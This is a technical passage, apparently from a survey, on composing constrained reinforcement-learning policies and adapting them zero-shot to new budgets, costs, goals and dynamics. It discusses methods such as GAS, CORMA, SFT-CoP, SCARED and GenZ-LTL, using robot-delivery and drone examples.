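|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, from task B | 10 | 0 | 6 | always A's delivery, at twice the budget |
| 6.67, correct | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | tie between the two deliveries |
| 10, from task A | 0 | 0 | 2 | always B's delivery, earning 6 |

The average of the two old multipliers, 5, also leads the robot to make A's delivery every time.

The operator could search for the correct multiplier, much as a Lagrangian method does. This is easy with this table, which lists the reward and cost of every option separately, but a stored policy contains no such list. The agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues can respond to a new multiplier, but only for the task it was trained on, and "A or B" is a new task.

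### "And": the minimum is only an upper bound

In the case of "and", suppose the robot has stored the value of every action as well as its policies. It has learned two tasks, one that forbids region X and one that forbids region Y, and it is now at a junction. In each task, a run that enters the forbidden region is worth −100.

| Action | Value when avoiding X | Value when avoiding Y | Minimum | True value when avoiding both |
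|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Right | −100 | 5 | −100 | −100 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | −100 |
| Back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum rule selects the middle, which leads to a fork where the robot cannot turn round. One exit crosses region X and the other crosses region Y. Each task allows the exit that the other forbids, so the middle has a value of 3 in both, but a robot that must avoid both regions has no safe exit. The robot should go back instead of taking the middle, which would end the run safely.

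The minimum of the two values is an upper bound on the joint value because the combined task is at least as demanding as either task alone. Any policy's return on the combined task is no higher than its return on "avoid X", which is no higher than the best value for "avoid X". The same holds for Y. The joint value reaches the bound only if a single policy can achieve that value on both tasks. Here, the two values of 3 come from policies that take different exits.

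*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound for finite MDPs, including those where outcomes are random and rewards arrive along the way. It defines "and" as the smaller of the two rewards at each step and "or" as the larger. The value for "and" is at most the minimum of the two value functions, and the value for "or" is at least their maximum.

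They also bound how far each estimate can be from the truth. This bound is the optimal value of another reinforcement learning task, whose reward measures how inconsistent the estimate is from one step to the next, so computing the bound requires solving that task. Dividing the largest one-step inconsistency by 1 − γ gives a bound that takes less computation, but an inconsistency of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 then allows an error of up to 10. Such a bound can still help further training, because the agent can reject value estimates outside it.

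The maximum can be wrong for "or" even without budgets. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019) prove in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* that it is exact under assumptions similar to those of the Boolean algebra, then give a counterexample with random outcomes. One action reaches a purple goal with probability 0.8, and a red or a blue goal with probability 0.1 each. A second reaches blue with probability 0.8, and red or purple with probability 0.1 each. A third reaches purple or blue with probability 0.5 each. For "purple or blue", the third action always succeeds, but the maximum rule rates it at 0.5 and the others at 0.8. An agent using the rule therefore picks one of the first two, which succeed 90% of the time.

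Averaging the value functions is another way to approximate "and". In the junction example, the averages for left, right, middle and back are −47.5, −47.5, 3 and 1, so this rule also sends the robot to the fork. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) analyse averaging for maximum entropy policies, where the combined reward is the average of the two rewards. They prove that the averaged value is an upper bound on the optimal value for the combined reward, and that its error is limited by how much the two policies disagree in future states.

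They measure disagreement with the Rényi divergence of order 1/2. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 60% and 40%, and the other with 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.04. For 90% and 10% against 10% and 90%, it is about 1.02. If one policy always takes the first action and the other always takes the second, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. This is a problem for constrained policies, because a CMDP with one budget has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. Two such policies are deterministic in almost every state, so their divergence is infinite in nearly every state where they disagree.

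Averaging can still work well in practice. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy for a robot arm to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. The stacking policy hit the obstacle in all ten trials and completed the stack in three. The avoidance policy never completed the stack. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and completed the stack in all ten trials. The two tasks were highly compatible, however, because the avoidance policy was also rewarded for approaching the block.

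Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) built less compatible tasks in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*. In one pair, a simulated point can reach three places. The first gives a reward of 1 in one task and 0 in the other, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives 0.75 in both. When the new reward is the average of the two, the third place is best, but neither trained policy goes there. Averaging failed on this task, as did generalised policy improvement (GPI), which rates each action by what the best stored policy would earn after taking it.

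Averaging overestimates the achievable return because it assumes the agent can achieve both tasks' best returns at once, while GPI underestimates it because it assumes the agent will follow one stored policy from the next step on. Hunt and colleagues correct the average by subtracting a learned function that predicts the future divergence between the policies. This gives the optimal policy in principle, but it requires more training for every pair of tasks, and the function is harder to learn for combinations of more than two. The failures also depend on the environment, since GPI nearly always found the best place in the same kind of task with a simulated four-legged robot.

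Systems that combine policies without values have less information to use. Sahni and colleagues trained a controller to switch at each step between a skill for evading a red enemy and one for evading a green enemy. It failed completely at evading both, because escaping one enemy could lead the agent towards the other. Blending the skills' actions carries a similar risk. Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026) write in *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* that a blend of two skills is not guaranteed to be competent in states where each is competent alone. If both skills drive the same joints, the blend may produce a command that neither would produce alone.

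### What would "not" mean?

It is unclear which part of a constrained task "not" should apply to. Applying it to the budget turns "at most one bump in twenty trips on average" into "more than one bump in twenty trips on average", an odd task that requires the robot to be dangerous. This differs from both "never bump into anyone" and "bump into someone on every trip".

With two budgets, the negation requires the robot to exceed at least one of them. Suppose both budgets are 1. One policy has costs of 1.5 and 0, and another has costs of 0 and 1.5. Each exceeds one budget, but an equal mixture of the two has costs of 0.75 and 0.75 and exceeds neither. The acceptable occupancy measures therefore no longer form a convex set, so the operator has to solve one problem for each budget and take the better result.

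With a negated reward, the robot tries to earn as little of the original reward as possible within the budget. Adamczyk and colleagues show that −Q is only a lower bound on the value of a negated reward. If an action leads to a junction where the robot can earn 10 or 6, then Q is 10 and −Q is −10. In the negated task, the robot would choose the option worth 6, so the true value is −6.

A stored policy doesn't help either. In the two-route example, the constrained policy takes each route half the time. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same policy, but the best policy for the negated reward always takes the long route.

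The most useful reading is probably "deliver anywhere except A, within the same budget". This resembles the "not" of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose rule needs a value for every goal. Their proof also assumes that the best path to a given goal is the same in every task, which may not hold under a shared budget. Changing the set of acceptable destinations can change the multiplier, and a different multiplier can change the best route to a destination that was acceptable all along, as in the two-route example.

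### Sequence: a budget belongs to a whole run

Suppose one policy reaches B at an expected cost of 0.5, and another goes from B to C at the same expected cost. Each is within its budget of 0.5, but without discounting, running one after the other has an expected cost of 1. If the budget of 0.5 applies to the whole trip, the sequence exceeds it.

The operator could instead divide the budget between the two legs before training. Giving each leg 0.25 would keep the total within 0.5 but may earn less reward than another split. Suppose the first leg is the two-route problem, which earns 6 + 4d with a budget of d, and the second is task A, which earns 10d. An even split earns 7 + 2.5 = 9.5, while giving the whole budget to the second leg earns 6 + 5 = 11. The stored multipliers are 4 for the first leg and 10 for the second, so moving budget to the second leg increases the total reward. But the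 first policy must then always take the long route, which it never learned to do.

Policies that take the budget as an input, such as those in *CORMA* (2026), could adjust to a new share of it. Something would still have to choose the shares, and the best ones depend on how much reward the agent can earn on every later leg.

The second policy's cost also depends on where the first one leaves the robot. Suppose the second policy costs 0 from the east door and 1 from the west door, and half of its training runs started at each, so its average cost in training was 0.5. If the first policy always ends at the west door, the second leg costs 1 and the whole trip costs 1.5. Gigliotti and colleagues describe a related problem with physical robots, in which an interrupted skill may leave the robot in a state from which the next skill cannot succeed. Stopping the robot before each switch usually avoids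 this, but a robot that stops before jumping loses the momentum of its run.

Switching between two policies that each meet a budget on average can exceed that budget. Suppose half of all days are busy. One policy costs 1 on busy days and 0 on quiet days, and the other costs 0 on busy days and 1 on quiet days, so both meet an average budget of 0.5. If the costlier policy is always the more rewarding one, a robot that picks the more rewarding policy each day incurs a cost of 1 every day. Choosing by coin toss each morning would keep the average at 0.5, but composition rules that take a maximum in each state do not choose at random.

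Limits on the worst moment of a run combine better, because when a run has two legs, its worst moment is the worse of the worst moments in each leg. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes values of this kind, often against an opponent who tries to make the system fail. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) gives an exact rule for reaching several targets in order while respecting constraints, as long as the constraints do not become stricter after the first target. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions, with Applications to Optimal Drug Dosing* (2026) gives similar rules for reaching two targets in either order, and for reaching a target while always avoiding an obstacle.

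These rules do not combine two independently trained policies. The method for ordered targets works backwards from the last target. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the value of the later task becomes a payoff at the end of the earlier one. The earlier task is then a new problem, and its solution takes into account where the later task will start.

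### Keeping the critics

The strongest objection to this argument is that an operator can keep more than the policy. Many constrained methods already train separate critics for reward and cost, which the operator could store and recombine. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a method called SFT-CoP.

Successor features are the expected discounted totals of several quantities under a given policy. Suppose a policy averages 0.9 deliveries and 0.2 bumps per run. If a new task gives a reward of 10 per delivery and a cost of 1 per bump, the policy's expected reward is 9 and its expected cost is 0.2, and the robot can calculate both without running the policy. SFT-CoP does this for every stored policy and every possible next action. It then estimates a new multiplier and picks the action with the best penalised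 value under any stored policy. Feng and colleagues point out that ordinary GPI does not guarantee the new policy will meet the constraint.

Separate critics for reward and cost solve much of the problem. In "A or B", they give the reward and cost of each option, which is enough to find the correct multiplier of 6.67. At the junction, a critic can predict how often the policy that avoids X enters Y. Such predictions show that both stored policies enter a forbidden region after going to the middle, so the robot correctly goes back.

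But SFT-CoP's method of estimating the multiplier fails on "A or B". To avoid training on the new task, it considers only complete stored policies and mixtures of them. The best of these is the policy for B, which earns 6 and stays under budget, so the estimated multiplier is 0. As a result, the robot makes A's delivery every time and uses twice its budget. The estimate is correct for the stored policies, but the robot then chooses among individual actions, which allows behaviour that uses more of the budget.

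Even the correct multiplier would leave a tie between the two deliveries. Feng and colleagues bound the difference in penalised value between the new policy and the best one. The bound grows with the error in the multiplier, the errors in the critics and the differences between the old tasks and the new one. A small difference in penalised value does not ensure safety. At the correct multiplier, always making A's delivery has the same penalised value as the true optimum, but its cost is twice the budget. SFT-CoP picks a single best action, so it cannot produce the required one-in-six mixture. Feng and colleagues leave open whether randomised policies can have a similar guarantee.

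Critics also predict only the outcomes of following the stored policies. Suppose the fork has a third exit that avoids both regions and is worth 2 in both tasks, so the robot should now go to the middle. Each stored policy would still take its own exit, worth 3, so the critics still predict that the middle leads into a forbidden region, and GPI sends the robot back for a value of 1. The minimum rule, which failed before, now succeeds because it sends the robot to the middle and then through the third exit, the only one without a value of −100 in either task.

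SFT-CoP did better in experiments than these examples might suggest. Feng and colleagues tested it on a four-room grid, a simulated robot arm and a Safety Gym navigation task. It generally had fewer failures than two other transfer methods, one that added the cost to the reward and one that penalised variable returns. In the four-room grid, re-estimating the multiplier led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and updating the estimate less often led to more failures. Some failures remained, partly because the agents were still exploring. The new tasks mostly changed the locations or rewards of goals, which is a milder test than combining tasks with "and" or "not".

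A larger library of policies would cover more alternatives. Forward-backward methods learn a family of policies that, in theory, contains an optimal one for every reward function, including every penalised reward. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that all of these policies may be deterministic. In their example, an agent with one state and two actions should take both actions equally often, and the family might not contain a policy that does this.

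To fix this, they train the family with an entropy bonus. They prove that the new family contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure, which would include a smooth penalty for exceeding the cost limit. The proof shows only that such a policy exists, so the agent still has to search for it when it is given the task.

An operator with a single budget can also restore the missing randomness by choosing randomly between two deterministic policies before each run, but finding the right policies and probabilities requires solving the CMDP for the combined task.

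## Zero-shot use under new budgets, costs, goals and dynamics

Many of the changes an operator needs a policy to handle are simpler than a new logical combination. In a CMDP, the budget changes when the limit on bumps becomes stricter, the cost function when a corridor closes to robots, the reward when parcels go to a new address, and the transition function when the floor becomes slippery. A standard constrained policy receives only the state as input, so none of these changes affects how it acts in a given state. Researchers have mostly studied the four kinds of change separately, and the evidence is much better for budgets than for the rest.

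### A new budget

In the two-route example, a robot trained for one budget has to retrain for another. The obvious remedy is to give it the budget as an input and train it on many budgets.

The budgeted MDP of Carrara and colleagues (2019) lets the operator change the budget without retraining as long as the cost function stays the same, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026). The constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC) of Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gives the budget to both the critics and the policy. CAPS (Chemingui and colleagues, 2025) trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost, then picks one to suit the budget.

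CCAC and CAPS use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded runs without acting in the environment. So does the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which Zuxin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. CDT treats control as a prediction problem. For each recorded step, it calculates the total reward and cost over the rest of the run, then learns to predict the recorded action from these totals and the recent history. At deployment, the operator enters a desired reward and a cost budget, and the program subtracts the reward received and cost incurred after each step.

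The requested reward must be achievable within the budget. If a run consists of 1,000 trips and the budget allows 500 through the food court, the highest possible reward is 500 × 10 + 500 × 6 = 8,000. If the operator asks for 9,000, no recorded run matches both the reward and the budget, and nothing in CDT's training gives the budget priority over the reward.

*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two learned functions that replace the operator's numbers with achievable ones. One estimates the highest reward that recorded behaviour earned within the budget, and the other the cost that came with it. *GAS* uses expectile regression because a plain maximum would give too much weight to lucky runs. Expectile regression penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. At a setting of 0.9, outcomes above the estimate get nine times the weight of those below. If rewards of 0 and 10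 are equally common, the estimate is 9. If only one run in 100 earns 10 and the rest earn 0, it is about 0.8.

The GAS policy then imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that did well within the budget. It trains on short segments of each run, so it can also learn from good stretches of poor runs. During training, GAS replaces the recorded totals with random targets, including mismatched ones, to prepare the policy for unrealistic requests. With the budget fixed at 20% of the maximum cost, GAS stayed within it as the requested reward rose. A version without the random targets did so only for a narrow range of requests.

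Liu and colleagues tested tight budgets of 10%, 20% and 30% of the maximum cost for each task, and loose budgets of 70%, 80% and 90%. The table averages results over eight tasks. A reward of 1 equals the best recorded run, and a cost of 1 equals the budget. The middle column counts how many of these eight tasks and four others had an average cost above the budget.

| Method | Tight budgets: reward, cost | Tasks over tight budgets, out of 12 | Loose budgets: reward, cost |
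|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66, 0.67 | 0 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| CDT | 0.67, 1.12 | 8 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58, 0.69 | 4 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| CCAC | 0.55, 1.31 | 7 | 0.61, 0.65 |
| FISOR | 0.36, 0.03 | 3 | 0.36, 0.03 |

Giving an agent the budget as an input does not guarantee that it will stay within that budget. CCAC takes the budget as an input, yet its cost on one tight-budget task was 3.96 times the limit. FISOR, which aims for strict safety, got no more reward under loose budgets than under tight ones. GAS used most of the extra allowance to get more reward.

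Each figure averages over three budgets, so it could hide an excess at one of them. Liu and colleagues also compared GAS with CDT at nine budgets from 10% to 90% of the maximum. GAS stayed below every budget, while CDT exceeded some, mostly those under 30%. All nine budgets lie within the range of costs used to train GAS, so the test shows that GAS can interpolate within that range. Liu and colleagues add that GAS selects good segments from safe recordings but cannot build a new safe run from parts of safe and unsafe ones.

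Several budgets are harder to handle than one because the recorded data may cover few of their combinations. Three budgets with nine levels each have 729 combinations. To address this, *CORMA* trains a separate "expert" network for each constraint to predict how much reward is realistic given what remains of that budget. A router network weights the experts according to the current state and the remaining budgets. The method multiplies the weighted predictions to get a single reward target, and an action network uses this target and the remaining budgets to choose actions.

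For example, suppose one expert predicts a reward of 90 with a standard deviation of 10, another predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and both have equal weight. The combined target is 66, closer to the more confident prediction. If 90 and 60 were the highest rewards achievable under each constraint alone, this target would be too high, because no policy that meets both constraints can earn more than 60. The router can compensate by giving the stricter constraint more weight, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

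The main test used nine tasks, each with limits on three costs: collisions or leaving an area, driving too fast, and driving too slowly. The researchers divided each cost by its budget and took the largest of the three ratios. On budget combinations absent from training, this ratio averaged 0.97 for CORMA and 1.85 for a version of CDT with several cost inputs. CORMA stayed below 1 on all nine tasks, while CDT did so on none. CORMA's average reward was 82.4 out of 100, against 85.2 for CDT. Without the experts and the router, CORMA's ratio rose to 1.48.

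The new budgets were very close to the old ones, however, with a root-mean-square difference of at most 5%. If only one of the three budgets changed, it changed by less than 9%. A further test on a drone task used differences of up to 15%, and CORMA still met all three limits. Neither test covered changes as large as an operator might make, such as halving a budget.

On budget combinations that appeared in the data, CORMA met the limits in 26 of 30 cases and exceeded them by up to 9% in the others. Some cases with new budgets may therefore also exceed the limits, even if the averages do not. CORMA did better in another test, in which the researchers removed every recorded run that satisfied the target budgets. To meet the limits, it had to combine pieces of different runs. It succeeded on all 12 tasks, while CDT succeeded on only one.

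### A new cost function

If the operator closes a corridor that used to be free, changing the policy's budget input does not help. The policy and its cost critic learned to limit visits to the old forbidden places, so a smaller budget only makes the robot avoid those places more.

Successor features, on which the transfer method SFT-CoP relies, separate where the robot goes from what it costs to be there. If φ(s, a) lists the features of a step, such as 1 for each labelled area the robot is in and 0 for the others, and the cost is a weighted sum w·φ(s, a), the expected future cost after action a is

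K(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a), where ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

The successor features ψ do not depend on the weights w. Suppose turning left leads to 0.8 expected visits to the food court and 0.1 to the loading bay, while turning right leads to 0.2 and 0.6. If only the food court has a cost, turning left costs 0.8 and turning right 0.2. If the operator moves the cost to the loading bay, turning left costs 0.1 and turning right 0.6, so left becomes the safer choice. The robot doesn't have to relearn how its actions affect its movements.

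Like any stored critic, ψ is computed for a robot that follows the old policy after the turn, so a large enough change in costs requires new successor features too.

SafeDSR, proposed by Girstl and colleagues, learns 128 features with a neural network, along with weights for reward and cost. It combines reward and cost with an ordinary Lagrangian multiplier. Because the features have no readable meaning, nobody can write down the weights for a new cost by hand. The agent has to fit them to samples from a few interactions with the environment, so SafeDSR adapts quickly but is not zero-shot.

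Those interactions can be unsafe, because an agent that learns about a new forbidden area by entering it has already broken the rule. If the operator can instead label recorded states with the new cost, the agent can fit the weights without taking that risk.

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a simulated two-dimensional maze, where each step in a marked area cost 1 and the budget was 5. They first trained it to avoid a diamond-shaped area, then replaced the diamond with a large square. Refitting only the reward and cost weights was enough to redirect the agent. In a harder test, they swapped the safe and costly areas, except for small connections to the start and the goal. The agent again found an acceptable path.

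Further training of the whole network tended to help when the researchers had first trained the features on random observations from the maze, but sometimes made performance worse when they had not. Girstl and colleagues suggest that the agent had no good features for areas it had previously avoided. This is a problem for safe reinforcement learning in general, because an agent that obeys its constraints collects little data about forbidden places, and the operator may later want to send it there. The evidence for adaptation consists mainly of plotted paths, since changing the costs makes the maze easier or harder and scores before and after are not comparable.

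With fixed costs, SafeDSR's advantage depended on the number of rooms in the maze. Over 500,000 steps in one room, it reached the goal within budget about 3,800 times, compared with about 8,200 for an ordinary Q-network trained on the penalised reward. The figures were about 2,100 and 100 in two rooms, and about 680 and almost none in three. However, the researchers had tuned SafeDSR for this maze and left the established methods at their default settings. In three rooms, SafeDSR's typical cost at the end of training was 5.8, slightly over the budget.

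The theory behind SFT-CoP, the method of Feng and colleagues, allows both rewards and costs to change, but in their experiments the hazards stayed in place. In the four-room grid, for example, the agent worked through 128 tasks. The values of the objects changed from task to task, but the traps and their cost stayed the same.

The agent also continued to learn for 20,000 steps on each of these tasks. When Feng and colleagues turned off random exploration after the 64th task, failures almost stopped. These results support safe transfer to new rewards but provide little evidence about transfer to new costs.

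### A new goal

Training a policy to deliver to one address doesn't train it to go to another. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input and is trained with a different goal in each run. The extended value functions of the Boolean task algebra also take a goal as an input, but they have no budget. Adding one would require deciding what the budget should apply to.

Suppose half of all deliveries go to the east wing at an expected cost of 0.1, and half to the west wing at an expected cost of 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the policy meets a budget of 0.5 set over all training runs. If the operator then sends the robot only to the west wing, it exceeds the budget by 80%. To prevent this, the budget has to hold for each goal separately, so the multiplier must also depend on the goal.

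Even then, the policy is reliable only for goals similar to those in training. A network can often interpolate between two neighbouring addresses, but a new address in an unfamiliar part of the building may lie behind hazards the network has never had to avoid, or have no route within the budget. The network will still output an action when the goal is impossible, because it was trained only on achievable goals and never learned to tell the difference.

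Feng and colleagues' robot arm experiment is an example of a narrow test of new goals. The arm trained on four goals, one in each of four directions, and the researchers then tested it on eight others. Four of the new goals were further out in the same directions, and four lay diagonally between the old ones at almost the same distance. Half of the new goals were at the centre of an unsafe circle, so for those goals the arm had to trade closeness against safety. The unsafe circles were in the same places as in training.

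### New dynamics

A change in dynamics can make a policy exceed its budget even if the policy, cost and goal stay the same. Suppose a robot in a shopping centre bumps into someone on 5% of trips, which is exactly its limit. If the centre becomes twice as crowded and the risk doubles, the same policy will bump into someone on 10% of trips. Giving the network the budget as an input does not solve this, because the network learned in the old environment how cautious it must be to achieve 5%.

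In one special case, the policy's loss of safety can be bounded. Engineers often train a drone's policy on a simplified model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt immediately. On the real drone, a low-level controller has to turn the motors to produce that tilt, and it lags slightly. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) bounds the loss of safety caused by this lag, without any further training.

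They train the policy on the simplified model with a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe region and a budget of δ on the expected total. A run that leaves the region at all costs at least 1, so the probability of leaving it is at most δ. This is one case where a budget on an average also gives a useful limit on individual runs. On the full system, the probability of staying in the safe region throughout is at least

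1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α).

e₀ is the initial gap between the commanded and actual tilt, and α is the share of the gap that remains after each step. D is the total expected change in the commands over the run, and β measures how much each change widens the gap. L measures how strongly a gap affects the drone's next position. The proof adds up the gaps over the run and multiplies the total by L to bound how far the real motion can depart from the simplified model.

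For example, if δ = 0.01, L = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.1, e₀ = 0 and D = 1, the drone stays safe with probability at least 97%. If it manoeuvres so much that D is 50, the lower bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Smoother commands or a better low-level controller would raise the bound. In a simulated navigation task with a four-rotor drone, Rabiei and colleagues also found that safety after transfer depended on how well the low-level controller tracked its commands.

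The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The drone's position and velocity do not affect how it tilts.
- When the actual tilt matches the command, the drone moves exactly as in the simplified model.
- The tracking gap shrinks at a known rate when the command stays constant.
- The total expected change in the commands has a known bound.
- Both systems start from the same distribution of positions and velocities.
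- A small error in tilt has a proportionally small effect on the distribution of next positions and velocities.

These assumptions suit a well-understood machine with a good controller. They exclude air resistance strong enough to tilt a fast-moving drone, and wind that the simplified model omits. The theorem also assumes that training has found the exact solution of the simplified CMDP. It therefore covers only the gap between a simplified model and the full machine, not arbitrary changes of environment.

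### Adapting through experience without new weights

When nobody can describe the change in advance, the agent has to discover it. In-context reinforcement learning lets an agent do this without updating its network's weights. Before deployment, the network trains on many tasks and receives a record of its earlier episodes on the current task as an additional input. It learns to use this record, so its behaviour on a new task can improve from one episode to the next.

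*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a budget to this approach. Its method, SCARED, is designed to keep the expected cost within the budget in every test episode, including the early ones when the agent is still learning about the task. The network also receives the remaining budget as an input.

A separate multiplier for each episode would require fixing the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for later episodes would receive fewer updates. With a single ordinary multiplier, a saving in one episode can cancel out an excess in another, as when the budget is 4 and two episodes cost 6 and 2. SCARED therefore uses one multiplier but applies it only to costs above the budget, so these two episodes incur a penalty of twice the multiplier. The multiplier rises or falls with the cost of the most expensive episode.

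Moeini and colleagues prove that if these updates converge to a fixed point, the resulting policy is optimal and stays within budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the problem has no duality gap and that each update finds the best policy for the current multiplier. It does not show that training will reach a fixed point, or that a network trained on one collection of tasks will remain safe on a very different one.

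The tests of SCARED used navigation tasks with goals and obstacles in different places from those in training, and new tasks with speed limits. Reward rose and cost fell as the agent gained experience, and the agent behaved more cautiously when given a smaller budget. SCARED outperformed both methods that imitate recorded learning histories and methods that update their weights on each new task. The navigation tests are stronger evidence than the robot arm experiment that SCARED works with new goals and costs, because the obstacles changed position as well as the goals.

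Because the cost fell over successive episodes, it was highest in the early ones. An agent with no record of a new building has to rely on what was typical in training, so if the building is unusual, the first few episodes there carry the most risk. The record also includes how the environment responded to each action, so the same approach could in principle adapt to changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor, but moving goals and obstacles does not test this.

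### Why these inputs are not formulas

The four kinds of change differ in what the operator can supply in advance and in what the agent still needs.

| Change | What the operator supplies | Further training or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | One number per constraint | None, within the range covered in training |
| Cost function | Weights on known features, or samples of the new cost | New weights, and usually a new multiplier |
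| Goal | A goal similar to those in training | None if the hazards are familiar |
| Dynamics | A low-level controller with known tracking errors | None if the assumptions hold; otherwise new experience |

An operator who can change all of these still cannot give the agent an arbitrary formula. For example, the earlier instruction ¬A U (B ∧ F C) forbids region A only until the robot has reached B. A cost w·φ(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, so it is the same for entering A before and after the visit to B. Adding the automaton state would solve this, but the agent would need to learn new successor features for each formula's automaton.

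The logical operators cause further problems. For "B or C", someone must choose the goal for a goal-conditioned policy, and the right choice depends on each route's cost and the remaining budget. For "and", CORMA can tighten its existing budgets, but a new constraint requires another expert and an action network trained with one more input. None of these inputs specifies which part of a constrained task "not" should apply to.

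An in-context agent might learn that A is forbidden only before B if its training included tasks of this kind. But it would have to enter A at the wrong time and incur costs to learn this, whereas an agent given the rule as a formula has it before making any mistakes.

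## Placing constrained learners under a compositional layer

An operator can give the formula to a planner instead of the learner. For ¬A U (B ∧ F C), the planner gets the reach-avoid tasks from the formula's automaton, and the robot only has to perform them in order. These designs differ mainly in which layer enforces the limits. The robot can avoid A on each leg, the planner can reject routes whose total cost is too high, or each can enforce some of the limits.

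### The lower layer enforces the limit

GenZ-LTL, the method of Guo and colleagues, trains a single policy for all reach-avoid tasks over a set of labels. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random subgoal, which consists of one combination of labels to reach and a set of combinations to avoid.
2. Reduce the robot's sensor readings to what matters for this subgoal.
3. Run the policy until it reaches the subgoal, violates it or runs out of time. Reaching it earns a reward of 1. The safety signal is 1 on a violation and −1 at every other step.
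4. Update the policy, a reward critic, a safety critic and a multiplier.

The safety critic learns a reachability value, here the largest future value of the safety signal. The multiplier is a network that takes the state and the subgoal as inputs, so the weight on safety can be high beside a forbidden region and zero elsewhere, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method uses the same weight everywhere.

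Step 2 keeps the number of different tasks manageable. Suppose a robot has a ring of distance sensors for each of four colours. For "reach blue while avoiding green and yellow", the policy receives only two rings of readings, one with the distances to blue and one with the distances to whichever of green and yellow is nearer. These readings don't identify the colours, so the policy can handle new colours without further training. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of colours from four to ten, the success rate fell only from 96% to 93%. A label that depends on a different kind of reading, such as speed, would still need training.

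At deployment, the planner works through the formula one subgoal at a time:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Search the automaton for paths that reach an accepting state and can keep returning to it. The next transition on each path gives a candidate subgoal, and the transitions that leave all such paths give the combinations to avoid.
3. Pick the candidate with the highest V_r − m·V_h, where V_r is the reward critic's prediction, V_h the safety critic's prediction and m the multiplier.
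4. Follow the policy until the automaton changes state, then return to step 2. If this takes too long, drop the candidate and try another.

The time limit in step 4 handles a case that *Skill Machines* excludes by assumption. If B and C never overlap, a robot that has chosen the automaton's direct transition from "Start" to "Done" stops trying when the limit expires and heads for B alone.

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four methods that also accept new formulas but have no explicit safety constraint. LTL2Action encodes the whole remaining formula, RAD-embeddings encodes an automaton, DeepLTL encodes the sequence of upcoming subgoals, and GCRL-LTL uses a heuristic to pick a sequence. They tested the methods on a 7 × 7 grid of letters and a simulated robot among coloured zones. The table gives the percentages of runs that satisfied and violated the formula, averaged over four formulas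 per column, with five seeds and 100 runs per seed.

| Method | Letters, simpler | Letters, harder | Zones, simpler | Zones, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98, 0 | 95, 0 | 99, 1 | 98, 1 |
| DeepLTL | 87, 0 | 76, 1 | 91, 4 | 87, 3 |
| RAD-embeddings | 90, 4 | 82, 7 | 94, 4 | 70, 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 87, 3 | 65, 11 | 88, 5 | 70, 9 |
| LTL2Action | 62, 7 | 24, 20 | 57, 17 | 12, 17 |

GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate in every column, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the formulas. Its policy receives only the current subgoal, so its input has the same form however long the formula is. DeepLTL's policy can take later subgoals into account, which helped it finish the simpler zone tasks in an average of 220 steps, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL. On the harder zone tasks, whose sequences were longer than those DeepLTL was trained on, DeepLTL averaged 505 steps and GenZ-LTL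 409. With a four-legged robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of runs on the simpler zone formulas and 93% on the harder ones, compared with 9% and 0% for DeepLTL.

It is less clear how much of this the safety constraint explains. The ablation removed only the sensor reduction, and Guo and colleagues infer the constraint's effect by comparing the ablated version with DeepLTL. But DeepLTL also differs in its policy's inputs and its training. A clean test would replace only the constraint in GenZ-LTL with an ordinary penalty.

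The constraint is also weak, because requiring the safety critic's prediction to be at most 0 can allow violation probabilities as high as 50%. When outcomes are random, a critic fitted by least squares learns the average of the signals 1 (violation) and −1 (no violation). If the probability of a violation is p, that average is 2p − 1, which is at most 0 whenever p is at most 50%. The measured violation rates are far lower, so the limit of 0 cannot explain them by itself. A violation also ends the episode and forfeits all further reward, which is probably much of the reason the rates are low.

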